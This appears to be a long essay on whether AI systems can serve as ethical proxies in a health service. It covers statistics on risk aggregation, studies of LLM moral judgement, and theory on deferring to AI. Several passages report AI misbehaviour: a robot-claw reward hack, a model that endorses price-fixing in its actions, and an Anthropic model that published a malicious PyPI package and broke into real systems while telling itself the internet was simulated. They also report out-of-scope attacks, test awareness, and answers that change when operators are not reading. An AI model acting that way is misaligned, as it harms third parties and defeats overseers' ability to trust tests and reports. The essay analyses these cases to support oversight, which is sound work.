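The principle gives little protection against bad judgement within the task if nobody notices it. An AI may also learn to keep people happy without doing what they want. In one experiment that Tallinn and Ngo describe, a person rewarded an AI for grasping a ball with a robotic claw, and the AI learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the ball. Tallinn and Ngo don't expect human evaluation alone to be enough in the long run.

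### One patient or ten thousand

An AI that represents people must represent someone in particular. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma asks whether an AI should act for the individual who would otherwise make each decision, such as the owner of a self-driving car, or for whoever controls many copies of the AI, such as the manufacturer or a regulator. Thoma calls this the moral proxy problem and shows that the choice matters a great deal when outcomes are uncertain.

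A patient might have to choose between two treatments. One gives 40 more months of healthy life for certain. The other has an even chance of giving 100 months or none. The second treatment gives 50 months on average, but the patient may reasonably choose the first.

Now suppose that a health service uses an AI to make this choice for 10,000 patients, whose outcomes are independent. The sure treatment yields 400,000 months in total. The gamble yields 500,000 on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how far the total is likely to stray from that average) of

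$$50 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 5{,}000.$$

The gamble would do worse than the sure treatment only if its total fell 20 standard deviations below average, and the chance of that is less than 1 in $10^{86}$. To someone responsible for the total, always choosing the sure treatment means giving up about 100,000 months of healthy life for nothing.

Thoma's own examples have the same structure. A rescue centre can send its team to an accident where it will certainly save one person, or to another where it has a 50% chance of saving three. Many people would choose the certain rescue, and Thoma finds this neither irrational nor immoral. Over 100 such choices, however, the certain rescues save 100 people, while the riskier ones save 150 on average and have less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100.

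The high-level view is less decisive than this makes it sound, because the totals leave out who gets what. About 5,000 of the 10,000 patients who take the gamble will get nothing. All 10,000 might have preferred the sure 40 months, in which case the health service would be overruling every one of them for a total that none of them experiences. An investor who owned all 10,000 gambles would have no such complaint, because the gains and losses would go to the same person, so the case for maximising the total is much stronger for a pension fund than for a hospital ward.

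It also depends on independence, which Thoma's examples assume and which copies of one AI may well lack. If any two patients' outcomes have a correlation $\rho$, the standard deviation of the total for $n$ patients is

$$50\sqrt{n\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)}.$$

With 10,000 patients, a correlation of just 0.01 between their outcomes raises the standard deviation of the gamble's total from 5,000 months to about 50,000. The sure total is then only two standard deviations below the gamble's average. In the extreme case, where every outcome depends on the same forecast, the gamble yields either a million months or none. Thousands of copies of an AI that share a mistaken belief about a drug are in effect making one large bet, and a health service could reasonably be as cautious about it as a single patient would be.

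Thoma finds serious considerations on both sides. Reasonable people differ over how much risk to accept, which is a reason for governments and companies to leave that choice to individuals. Individuals may also feel responsible for what their AI does, and this is a burden when the AI makes a choice they would never have made. But designers do decide thousands of cases at once, and ignoring the combined result would mean ignoring what they are doing. An AI that acts for the high-level decision maker, however, centralises choices that individuals used to make, and some of those choices will conflict with careful human judgement about the individual case.

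Thoma thinks compromise isn't possible, because somebody has to decide whether the problem is one choice or 10,000 before anyone can start solving it. That decision also affects oversight, since a doctor reviewing one patient's file may see a reckless gamble where an auditor reviewing the whole programme sees an excellent policy, and both may be reading the figures correctly.

An AI that acts for a single user faces the difficulty too. Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, distinguish AIs that represent their users, and so should copy their attitudes to risk, from AIs that are tools for getting good results. They point out that a person's attitudes can conflict. A saver may want to avoid risky investments this year and also want to avoid being poor in retirement. In a hypothetical comparison they reproduce from the broker Charles Schwab, $10,000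 invested from 1970 to 2014 would have grown to about $390,000 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. But the aggressive portfolio's maximum loss was 44%, against 14% for the conservative one. An AI that copied the saver's caution each year could leave them much poorer in retirement.

When an AI doesn't know how much risk someone would accept, the philosopher Lara Buchak recommends that it assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this accounts for the harm of exposing people to losses but ignores the harm of denying them a chance at something better. In the treatment example, a patient who would have gambled on 100 months has a legitimate complaint if the AI settles for 40 without telling them.

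### Replacing the committee with a prediction

If an AI can predict human judgement well enough, it may not need to consult the people themselves. For example, an ethics committee that reviews the AI's proposals is, among other things, a physical system that receives a proposal, discusses it and produces a verdict. An AI that is good at predicting physical systems could predict the verdict and treat it as feedback on the proposal. If the prediction is accurate, the meeting adds nothing. It may even make things worse, since an AI could flatter or mislead the members of a real committee, while a prediction built into its decision-making would be better protected.

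*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to keep people involved. One is that human values continue to change. Another is that humans are, by definition, more accurate than AI about what humans prefer. People plainly do misjudge their own values, so a more plausible version of this second claim is that a value no human holds or would endorse is not a human value, however elegant the AI's argument for it. Jain and colleagues also doubt that an AI could work out what people want in completely new situations without asking them.

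None of this refutes the argument, which assumes that the prediction is accurate. But someone would have to check that accuracy, and the obvious way is to hold real meetings and compare their verdicts with the AI's predictions. To be 95% confident that the AI mispredicts fewer than one verdict in 100, the health service would need about 300 correct predictions in a row, with the committee deciding each case before it saw the AI's answer. The result would apply only to cases like the ones tested, and only until the members' values changed. Jain and colleagues add that a capable AI might learn to scheme and sabotage the process of rating it, which would make good test results weaker evidence of accuracy.

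An AI could also make the committee's weaknesses matter more by testing many proposals on the predicted committee. Suppose a bad proposal has one chance in 1,000 of getting past the real committee, which sees ten proposals a year. Even if all ten were bad, one would get through only about once a century. An AI that tests 10,000 bad proposals on a perfect prediction of the same committee will find about ten that pass. It will have found arguments that would mislead the real members without anyone having misled them, and it may put forward whichever of these proposals scores best on its own flawed criteria.

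The argument does show that an AI with a good record could spare a committee many routine meetings, and members might then spend their time on unfamiliar cases and a random sample of ordinary ones. But if the AI replaced the committee entirely, it would gradually have no real judgements left to predict. After ten years without a meeting, no practised committee would exist, and the AI would be calculating what one might have thought if it had kept meeting. Whether a predicted vote carries the authority of a real one is a separate question.

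### Moral knowledge without a social life

In *Can Artificial Intelligence Make High-Stakes Decisions?*, Frank DeVita distinguishes the factual side of a high-stakes decision from its moral side, which concerns how people treat each other and what they owe one another. People learn the moral side by living among others, which gives them empathy and a sense of how others will react to their actions. DeVita argues that an AI cannot have this experience and therefore lacks the moral knowledge that such decisions require. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that people's moral decisions affect their own lives, which is not true of a language model. It also warns that good answers to moral questions don't show that a model has any moral understanding or concern.

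DeVita's main example is an emergency department that receives more casualties from a motorway pile-up than its staff can treat. Doctors go back and forth between medical facts and moral considerations as the situation changes, and DeVita argues that this mixture is too complex to compute. This is the weakest part of the case because it is a forecast about what AI will be unable to do, and such forecasts have a poor record.

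An obvious answer to DeVita is that an AI could learn from the judgements of people who have the experience. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Joshua Skorburg, whose work DeVita discusses, propose this for kidney allocation. Surveys would identify the features that people consider morally relevant, such as age and time on the waiting list. Designers would then remove bias from the results and combine them with ethical rules.

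DeVita replies that people often depart from their own rules, sometimes rightly, and that what people in a data set would do is not necessarily what anyone ought to do. DeVita adds that even a perfect list of relevant features wouldn't determine how much each should count, for instance whether a patient's overall health matters more than years of waiting. The last two points are sound but have little to do with AI's lack of a social life, because a committee of experienced doctors would also disagree about health and waiting time, and their shared opinion could also be wrong. On the first point, a system that learns from cases can learn the exceptions along with the rules.

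The remaining claim is that some moral knowledge comes only from experience. Yet people regularly make good judgements about lives they haven't lived. A doctor who has never given birth can learn from patients' accounts what matters to them in labour, and language models have learned from an enormous number of such accounts. DeVita could answer that the doctor has been frightened and in pain before, which is partly why the doctor understands the patients. It is hard to say how much of the doctor's competence depends on those experiences.

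Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, thinks that for practical purposes an AI doesn't need moral understanding to stand in for human ethical judgement. Brophy assumes that language models have none and asks only whether their behaviour reliably approximates that of a human moral agent. This includes responding to morally relevant facts, accepting correction and giving reasons that people find satisfactory. A system that does all this, with adequate safeguards, can serve as a "causal proxy for human moral action". *Artificial Persons* (2026) supports the view that current systems can do a good deal of this. It reports that they can identify the morally relevant features of new cases and are more consistent than typical human subjects when the framing varies. DeVita's most disturbing evidence, lawsuits accusing ChatGPT of encouraging a suicide and a murder, counts against an AI on Brophy's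 view too, because a system that did such things would not be reliable.

Brophy's standard seems right for a job that people can test thoroughly. If an AI has allocated thousands of kidneys in ways that patients and doctors accept on reflection, it would be odd to dismiss it because it lacks friendships. Cases unlike anything in its record are harder. People expect a trusted colleague to respond sensibly to something new partly because the colleague cares about roughly the same things for roughly the same reasons. With an AI, they have only its past behaviour and whatever researchers can learn about its inner workings, and two systems that behaved identically in every test could still respond differently to the first epidemic of an unknown disease. Brophy concedes that current tools cannot rigorously guarantee moral competence. Reliability also has to be measured against something. Researchers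 can measure how closely a predicting proxy agrees with human judgement, but they have no such benchmark for an independent proxy.

### Reasons that nobody could follow

An AI might also have good moral reasons that people cannot understand. *Bounded Morality* (2026) describes moral reasoning as inference under limited time, information and computing capacity. It suggests that designers should aim for moral reasoning that grows with a system's capacity, rather than try to copy human judgements. But the proposal measures improvement against a fixed moral objective, which somebody still has to choose.

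Some of this extra reasoning would exceed human reasoning only in quantity. The AI's case for the hepatitis programme might rest on 40,000 small effects on patients, carers and employers, each easy to understand. Nobody could hold them all in mind, but reviewers could examine any effect they chose and argue about its weight. As with other long arguments, the risk would be that something important is missing.

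Lu thinks a superintelligent AI might devise ethical models as far beyond human understanding as human morality is beyond ants, and finds that the main theories about the nature of ethics give people little guidance on how to respond. Relativists, who hold that moral truth varies with culture or outlook, can note that humans and the AI disagree but cannot say who should give way. Realists, who believe in objective moral facts, have to admit that the AI is more likely than people to discover them, which is a reason to trust it but offers little help to people who decide not to.

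Lu compares moral competence with skill at the board game Go, where professional players began to study and adopt moves that the program AlphaGo discovered. But the players could see that AlphaGo kept winning before they understood why. A health service that followed a moral argument it could not understand would have no comparable result to check the argument against, even after thirty years.

A predicting proxy would never act on a reason of this kind, because nobody now accepts it. An informed proxy wouldn't either, as long as the better-informed people it imagines are still recognisably human. A reason can't persuade them if no amount of information or patience could make it clear to them. Yudkowsky's proposal might allow such a reason, because it also imagines people as more intelligent, and somebody intelligent enough might understand it. But the more the imagined people differ from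 real ones, the weaker the AI's claim to represent anybody alive, and the closer it comes to being an independent proxy, whose mistakes people are least able to recognise.

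## Evidence on the reliability of AI ethical judgement

Most research on AI moral judgement measures how closely a model's verdicts match people's. This is the right test for a system meant to stand in for people by predicting their judgements, but a weaker one for a system meant to improve on their current views.

### Agreement with human choices

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare when a crash is unavoidable. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, put up to 10,000 dilemmas of this kind to 75 configurations of language models, ranging from 0.27 billion to a trillion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training). The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, number and social status and whether they were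 crossing the road legally. For each factor Takemoto calculated how much it changed the chance that the model would spare a character, $m_i$, and compared this with the figure for the human participants, $h_i$. The distance between a model and the public is then

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{9} (m_i - h_i)^2}.$$

Larger models came closer to the public. Distance fell roughly in proportion to $S^{-0.10}$, where $S$ is the number of parameters. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. Size accounts for only half of the variation between models. Models that reason at length before answering also came closer, especially the small ones. Release date made no measurable difference, but 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, a short period for detecting a trend.

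The distance is measured to an average, which may not be anyone's opinion. If half the public would always save the young and the other half ignored age, the average would be a moderate preference for the young, and a model with that preference would score as a perfect match on age. The average may not be admirable either. If participants tended to save executives before homeless people, a model could improve its score by doing the same.

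Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found the opposite trend. Kirgis gave models a survey based on moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into a few basic kinds, such as care, fairness and loyalty. The models' answers differed from those of a nationally representative human sample, and more capable models differed more. The two results are compatible because they come from different questions and different groups of people, but together they rule out a general claim that more capable models agree more with humans.

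The choice of group matters for training as well as testing. Delphi, an early system built to make moral judgements, learned from 1.75 million human verdicts, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most came from educated crowd workers in the United States. A Scottish health service that used such a system would be applying those workers' priorities. The same overview reports that language models' moral judgements match people's well in some languages and poorly in others, so the priorities could also depend on the language staff wrote their requests in.

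High agreement can also come from easy questions. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes a 2023 experiment in which moral ratings from the now long-obsolete GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.95 with human ratings across 464 scenarios. A correlation that high is much easier to reach if the scenarios range from trivial to appalling, since almost everyone ranks those the same way. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) summarises earlier research as showing that models match human preferences in clear cases but are uncertain or show exaggerated biases in complex ones, where a health service is more likely to need help.

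### Ratings of moral advice

Another approach is to ask people whose moral advice is better. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024) describes the comparative moral Turing test, in which a judge reads answers from a person and an AI and decides which are more moral. The AI passes if the judge rates its answers at least as highly as the person's. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research of this general kind in which people perceived models' moral advice and justifications as comparable to or better than those of professional ethicists.

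These ratings measure how good the advice seems to its readers, which has some value because people will not accept an ethical proxy whose reasons they find repellent. But readers may give the AI's answer a higher rating than the ethicist's either because the AI reasoned better or only because it wrote more persuasively. *Tracing Moral Foundations* describes "moral mimicry", in which a model adapts its justifications to the apparent identity of the person asking. An AI that defended the same hospital closure to a socialist in terms of equality and to a conservative in terms of thrift might get high ratings from both without having weighed the closure any better.

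### Rewording the question

An ethical judgement should not depend on morally irrelevant details of presentation. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether AI models meet this standard in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, using 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had one AI model rewrite the posts without changing the underlying conflict, and collected more than 129,000 verdicts from four others: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. They also varied the instructions on a smaller sample. Each verdict blamed the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or declined to judge.

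| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (same question repeated) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A remark meant to sway the verdict | 10.8% |
| The point of view of the narration | 24.3% |
| Model explains before giving its verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to a separate system message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits changed the verdicts no more often than repeating the question did. Retelling the story from another point of view changed about a quarter of them, and so did moving the instructions, which has no bearing on who was at fault. The figure for moving the instructions is less reliable than the others because, with no instructions, the models gave free-form advice that another model had to convert into verdicts. Two people who tried the same conversion agreed only 66% of the time. Even so, the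 share of verdicts that blamed the narrator alone fell from 38% to 9%, which is a big change to result from a choice that a software designer might make quickly.

The remarks meant to sway the verdict are harder to interpret, because some add evidence. In one post, a narrator tried to talk an anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva replaced the narrator's closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming the narrator. A person might do the same, since the remark suggests that the narrator hasn't listened to the girlfriend's complaint.

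When the content changed, verdicts that everyone was at fault changed 50.6% of the time, compared with 8.9% for verdicts that only the other party was at fault, so the instability was concentrated in the ambiguous cases. Longer reasoning did not remove it, as four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. The percentages may be out of date because all these models are well behind today's, but the method still applies.

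van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not put the reworded stories to people, whose moral judgements also vary with framing. *Artificial Persons* reported that current systems are more consistent than typical human subjects in this respect, so people might have done worse. An AI's inconsistency can do more damage, though, because one system makes so many decisions. If a health service replaced patients' own letters with third-person summaries, a hundred doctors would probably react in a hundred different ways, whereas a single AI might change a quarter of its verdicts overnight, many of them in the same direction.

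Rewording a moral question can reveal an AI's errors even when nobody knows the right answer. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) pairs positive and negative wordings of a moral question, such as whether a hospital may override a patient's refusal of treatment. An AI that says both that the hospital may do this and that it must not has contradicted itself. The rate of inconsistency also gives a minimum error rate. If two equivalent wordings get different verdicts in 24% of cases, and each case has only one right verdict, then at least one of the two verdicts is wrong in each of those cases, and the average error rate across both wordings is at least 12%. The test gives no maximum error rate, because an AI can give the same wrong verdict to both wordings.

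### From verdicts to actions

When an AI system sets a budget or runs a hospital's computers, its stated ethical judgements are useful evidence only if it acts on them, and it may not. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Fable 5 described price-fixing as unethical, then later found reasons to engage in it during a business evaluation.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four much more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' computer systems. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, a standard cybersecurity test in which it has to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

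To solve its exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It had looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, but found a disposable email address instead. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database. Throughout, it described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

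The model noted that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In its next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack and not okay, but then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. Its moral principle was sound and would have satisfied an examiner who asked about the ethics of such attacks. Its error was factual, and convenient because it allowed the model to continue the task.

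Anthropic then showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received during the incident, one at a time and without their context. The copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, whereas the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly identified only about 1% as real. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because Anthropic asked the copies directly, while the original model's reasoning took no position on 27% of the outputs. But it described the other 72% as part of the simulation.

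The model had been given false information in its instructions, so it may have made a sincere mistake, which would be easier to excuse. To test this, Anthropic reran the incident from just before the model committed to its plan, adding evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the exercise about 45% of the time, much as before. Only telling the model outright that the server was live on the public internet reliably stopped the upload by the original route. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when given immediately before the next action, but 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

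The other models made different mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that it had permission to attack. An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a full replica. The model stopped once it realised its mistake, but in most of Anthropic's reruns it carried on, so stopping the first time may have been luck.

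The circumstances were unusual, because the models had been told to hack something and were running without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. Its later models also did better in a simulated version of the exercise, where Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Most worrying for anyone choosing an ethical proxy, Anthropic's checks before release did not reveal the problem. Its testers had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution, and unfamiliar situations are almost by definition ones that testers have not thought of.

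The incidents also suggest a risk for long projects. An AI that has spent months developing a hepatitis programme might explain away the first reports that patients are not finishing their treatment, even though a fresh copy of the same AI would see their importance at once. Showing key evidence to a fresh copy is a simple precaution that people can take even if they can't judge the programme themselves.

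### What 300 successful tests can establish

The health service needed about 300 correct predictions in a row to be 95% confident that its AI mispredicted fewer than one committee verdict in 100. If an AI fails in a share $p$ of cases, the chance that it makes no errors in $n$ randomly chosen cases is $(1-p)^n$. For a failure rate of 1% and 300 cases, this is $0.99^{300}$, or about 4.9%. More generally, $n$ correct predictions in a row give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below roughly $3/n$.

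The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same source as the tests. Suppose that 2% of an AI's real decisions are of a kind that the tests never included. It might get every one of them wrong, so its overall failure rate could be as high as

$$0.98 \times 1\% + 2\% \approx 3\%.$$

Increasing the number of tests from 300 to 30,000 would reduce the first term to almost zero but would not change the 2%. In the health service, the test cases might be one-year decisions with known results, and the untested cases might be choices between patients today and patients in 2056, where an error would do the most harm.

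The calculation also assumes that somebody recognises a failure when it happens. If reviewers recognise only a share $r$ of failures, a clean record over $n$ cases limits the failure rate to about

$$\frac{3}{rn}.$$

For 300 cases, the limit is 2% if reviewers recognise half of the failures, 10% if they recognise a tenth, and 100% if they recognise a hundredth. When humans cannot evaluate the decisions, the share of failures that reviewers recognise, $r$, may be close to zero, and nobody can measure it because that would require a list of the failures that reviewers missed.

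Examiners can test a new doctor on some diseases and extrapolate to the rest because they know a lot about how human competence carries over from one disease to another. They know much less about how competence carries over in AI. Passing many different kinds of test, including some designed after training, is the best available substitute for that knowledge, although it doesn't measure the AI's reliability as a percentage.

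OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows both the value and the limits of varied tests. Three tests measured whether the model would stay within its assigned task. In the first, developers planted a tempting target outside the task during very difficult hacking problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on it 55.4% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. In the second, built after Astra's training had finished, Astra never tried to get round a second AI that had blocked one of its actions. These perfect scores did not carry over to the third test, the UK AI Security Institute's own simulation of a difficult cybersecurity exercise, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra went after targets on the internet in 60 of 499 runs, which fell to 2 in 500 when the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. OpenAI warns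 that a rate of zero in such tests does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

### Knowing that it is a test

Test results are also less informative if a model can tell that it is being tested, since it may behave differently when it isn't. On simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found signs of this awareness in GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, ran its own tests of GPT-6 Astra for deception and sabotage and found such signs 41.1% of the time at one high setting for reasoning effort and 50.6% at the maximum. Partly for this reason, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had observed were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing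 it was being evaluated than GPT-6 Astra had.

A model can notice that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. When OpenAI left out the coding tasks on which either model's reasoning mentioned being evaluated, GPT-6 Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. This is good evidence that GPT-6 Astra's improvement is not only a response to being tested, but leaving out those tasks accounts only for awareness that a model puts into words, and Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra often recognised tests silently. Some evidence also suggests that a model's answers depend on who will read them. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 incident to ask whether the model's actions might be doing real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% of the time when told that its operators would not read the answer.

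A system that can tell tests from real use might also be able to tell decisions that people can check from those they can't. If it handled the two differently, ordinary testing would not reveal this, because people can only score the decisions they can check. Nobody has shown that current models behave this way, but good results on checkable decisions can't rule it out.

### Training a strong model on weak judgements

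Perhaps an AI could learn from human judgement on cases that people can assess and apply it correctly to cases that they can't. Weak-to-strong generalisation attempts this by training a stronger model on labels from a weaker supervisor. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in 2023. No system was then superhuman enough to test the idea directly, so they used an analogy. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) explains that a weak model stands in for the human supervisors and a strong model for the superhuman system.

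The weak model labels a set of examples, making some mistakes, and the strong model trains on those labels. Researchers then compare it with an identical strong model that trained on the correct answers. The usual measure is the share of the performance gap recovered,

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{A_{\text{trained on weak labels}} - A_{\text{weak}}}{A_{\text{trained on correct answers}} - A_{\text{weak}}},$$

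where $A$ is accuracy. If the weak model scores 60%, the strong model reaches 80% with its labels, and correct answers would have taken it to 90%, then the PGR is 20/30, or about 67%. In the best-known of the 2023 results, GPT-4 learned language tasks from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and came close to the performance of GPT-3.5.

A strong model can outperform its only supervisor. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the strong model should already have learned the task well in its earlier training, so the supervisor only needs to draw out that ability. Burns and colleagues encouraged this by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions.

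The main danger is that the strong model learns the supervisor's mistakes too. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* that strong models fit the wrong labels closely, and that discarding those labels can leave a poorer set of questions, so the model does badly on hard ones. Their remedy improves the labels and the questions in separate stages. On two mathematical benchmarks, it recovered up to 100% of the performance gap for some models.

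Ethical judgement is less promising, because human mistakes about ethics are often systematic. In a hypothetical example, two supervisors each label 80% of cases correctly. The first makes random errors, which a strong model trained on thousands of labels can learn to ignore. The second errs only on the 20% of cases that involve care for the dying, which this supervisor always undervalues. These errors follow a consistent pattern, so the better the model learns the labels, the more consistently it will undervalue care for the dying too. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges the general risk that a weak model's biases will pass to the strong one.

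Success is also harder to measure. The PGR formula requires the accuracy of a model trained on correct answers, and there is no agreed set of correct answers for an independent proxy. Researchers could use a benchmark of ordinary human moral verdicts, but a PGR of 100% would then mean only that the model had learned to reproduce those verdicts.

Researchers could run a better experiment with an informed proxy. They could train a model on people's quick answers to questions about health spending, then test it against the verdicts of citizens who had studied the same questions for several weeks. If the model came closer to the considered verdicts than the quick answers did, it would have learned something about what people think on reflection, even though its training labels recorded only quick answers. The experiment would be slow and expensive, and it would test the model only against judgements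 that citizens can reach after a few weeks of study.

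## When to defer to a system whose decisions cannot be checked

A health service needs a budget every year, even though an AI's ethical judgement may remain in doubt after years of testing. Its officials can write the budget themselves or defer to the AI and act on its judgement without checking it. People already defer to each other in this way. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) points out that investors rely on advisers who charge fees the investors would rather not pay, and patients rely on doctors who spend less time on their cases than the patients would like. In both cases, the expert's competence makes up for the difference between their values and the client's.

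### What supports trust in a doctor

A competent adviser could use that competence to steal from clients, so clients need other reasons for trust. A fund manager has a record of past returns. A negligent doctor may lose a lawsuit or a licence, and patients can ask a rival doctor for a second opinion or leave. These reasons for trust all weaken, some more than others, when the expert is more capable than anyone available to judge the work.

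A track record is still useful when anyone can judge the results. An investor can see that a fund has doubled without understanding the manager's strategy, but there is no comparably simple way to tell whether a thirty-year health budget has succeeded.

Liability for negligence depends on expert judgment. Courts usually decide whether a doctor was negligent by asking other doctors, and if none of them can follow an AI's reasoning, none can testify that the reasoning was careless. A law could instead make the developer pay for bad outcomes regardless of the reasoning. Experts would not need to evaluate the reasoning, but the law would only cover harms that somebody can trace to the decision.

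Consulting rival experts is of limited help, because a layperson has to choose between them. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the classic statement of this problem. A layperson can try to settle the disputed question directly, which is unlikely to work, or assess which expert is more reliable. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that laypeople can do this well even with human experts. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, adds the case where every expert may have interests that conflict with the layperson's, or where the layperson doesn't know which of them do. Consulting a second AI raises both problems. If it was trained on similar data, its agreement is weak evidence, because it may share the first one's mistakes. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong.

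An organization that wants to stop using an AI system needs another way to make its decisions. A health service that has dismissed its planners can't easily stop using its AI, and even a service that kept them would need to notice a reason to switch.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects AI preemptionism, the position that users should always follow an AI that reliably outperforms them. The argument for preemptionism is that users who mix the AI's verdict with their own opinions will sometimes replace a better answer with a worse one, as did the reviewers who turned 95 good decisions into 80. But an AI may lack a fact that its user has, and its record can make people assume that it has already considered everything. A human expert who hesitates, contradicts themselves or breaks the rules of their field also alerts clients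 that something is wrong, while AI systems often give no such warning.

Lange recommends that people treat the AI's verdict as one strong reason among their own. They should defer by default, but withhold or revisit their deference when the question lies outside the area where people have validated the AI, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have relevant evidence that the AI probably didn't consider. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues that offers some support. People who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than people who stayed engaged with the reasoning, though this result matters less when scrutiny cannot reveal anything useful.

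In the health service, new evidence is the most practical of these grounds. A local manager may know that the clinic the AI has chosen for its hepatitis programme is about to close. Recurring errors are harder to use, because somebody has to recognise them. The requirement of a validated area is the most restrictive, because nobody has validated any AI on weighing a dying patient's comfort against benefits in 2056. Taken literally, Lange's rule means that officials should not defer on the questions they most need help with. That may be right, but Lange is concerned with what people should believe. Officials also have to act, so they need a way to compare the risk of deferring with the results of deciding alone.

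### Accuracy, alignment and reach

Herrmann and colleagues offer such a comparison, which depends on three properties of the AI. Epistemic accuracy is how well its beliefs match the facts. Value alignment is how closely its objectives match those of the people delegating. Reach is the range of decisions and options open to it, which may include options that people don't have.

The most demanding form of delegation is to let the AI make any decision whatever. Write $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ for an average calculated with the officials' own beliefs, and $C$ for whatever the AI would choose. Officials should delegate everything only if, for every possible set of options and every option $O$ in it,

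$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \ge \mathbb{E}_\pi[O].$$

If the AI shares their values, this is equivalent to a condition called total trust, as Dorst and colleagues proved in 2021. For every quantity $X$ and every number $t$, officials who learn that the AI expects $X$ to be at least $t$ must then expect the same:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[X \mid \mathbb{E}_{\text{AI}}(X) \ge t] \ge t.$$

If the AI estimates that the hepatitis programme will yield at least 2,000 years of healthy life, the officials must come to expect at least 2,000 too. They must trust its estimates of flu deaths and the price of bandages in the same way.

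If values can differ, the AI must be almost perfectly aligned. Herrmann and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that officials who learned exactly what the AI believes and values would have to agree with its preferences between any two options. If they still disagreed about one pair, there would be a possible decision in which only that pair mattered, and delegating that decision would be a mistake.

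People can choose to delegate only a narrow range of decisions, within which disagreement matters much less. In one of the paper's examples, an adviser always puts the chance of rain at 60% or 40%, and the client knows that 60% means certain rain and 40% means none. After hearing the forecast, the client would bet differently from the adviser. But if the adviser must place the bet, delegating is never worse for the client than betting without a forecast.

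For narrower delegation, Herrmann and colleagues consider proposals that the decider can only accept or reject. Rejecting one has a payoff of zero. Let $\pi(\omega)$ be the probability of a state of the world $\omega$, let $g_\omega$ be the payoff from accepting proposal $g$ in that state, and let $\mu$ describe the mix of proposals that the decider will face. The expected loss from a way of deciding, $D$, is

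$$L^{\mu}(D) = \sum_{\omega} \pi(\omega) \int_{\text{errors}} |g_\omega| \, d\mu(g),$$

where an error is accepting a proposal that turns out badly or rejecting one that would have turned out well. The expected gain, $G^{\mu}(D)$, is the same sum over good proposals that the decider accepts. The score is $S = L - G$, lower scores are better, and people should delegate when

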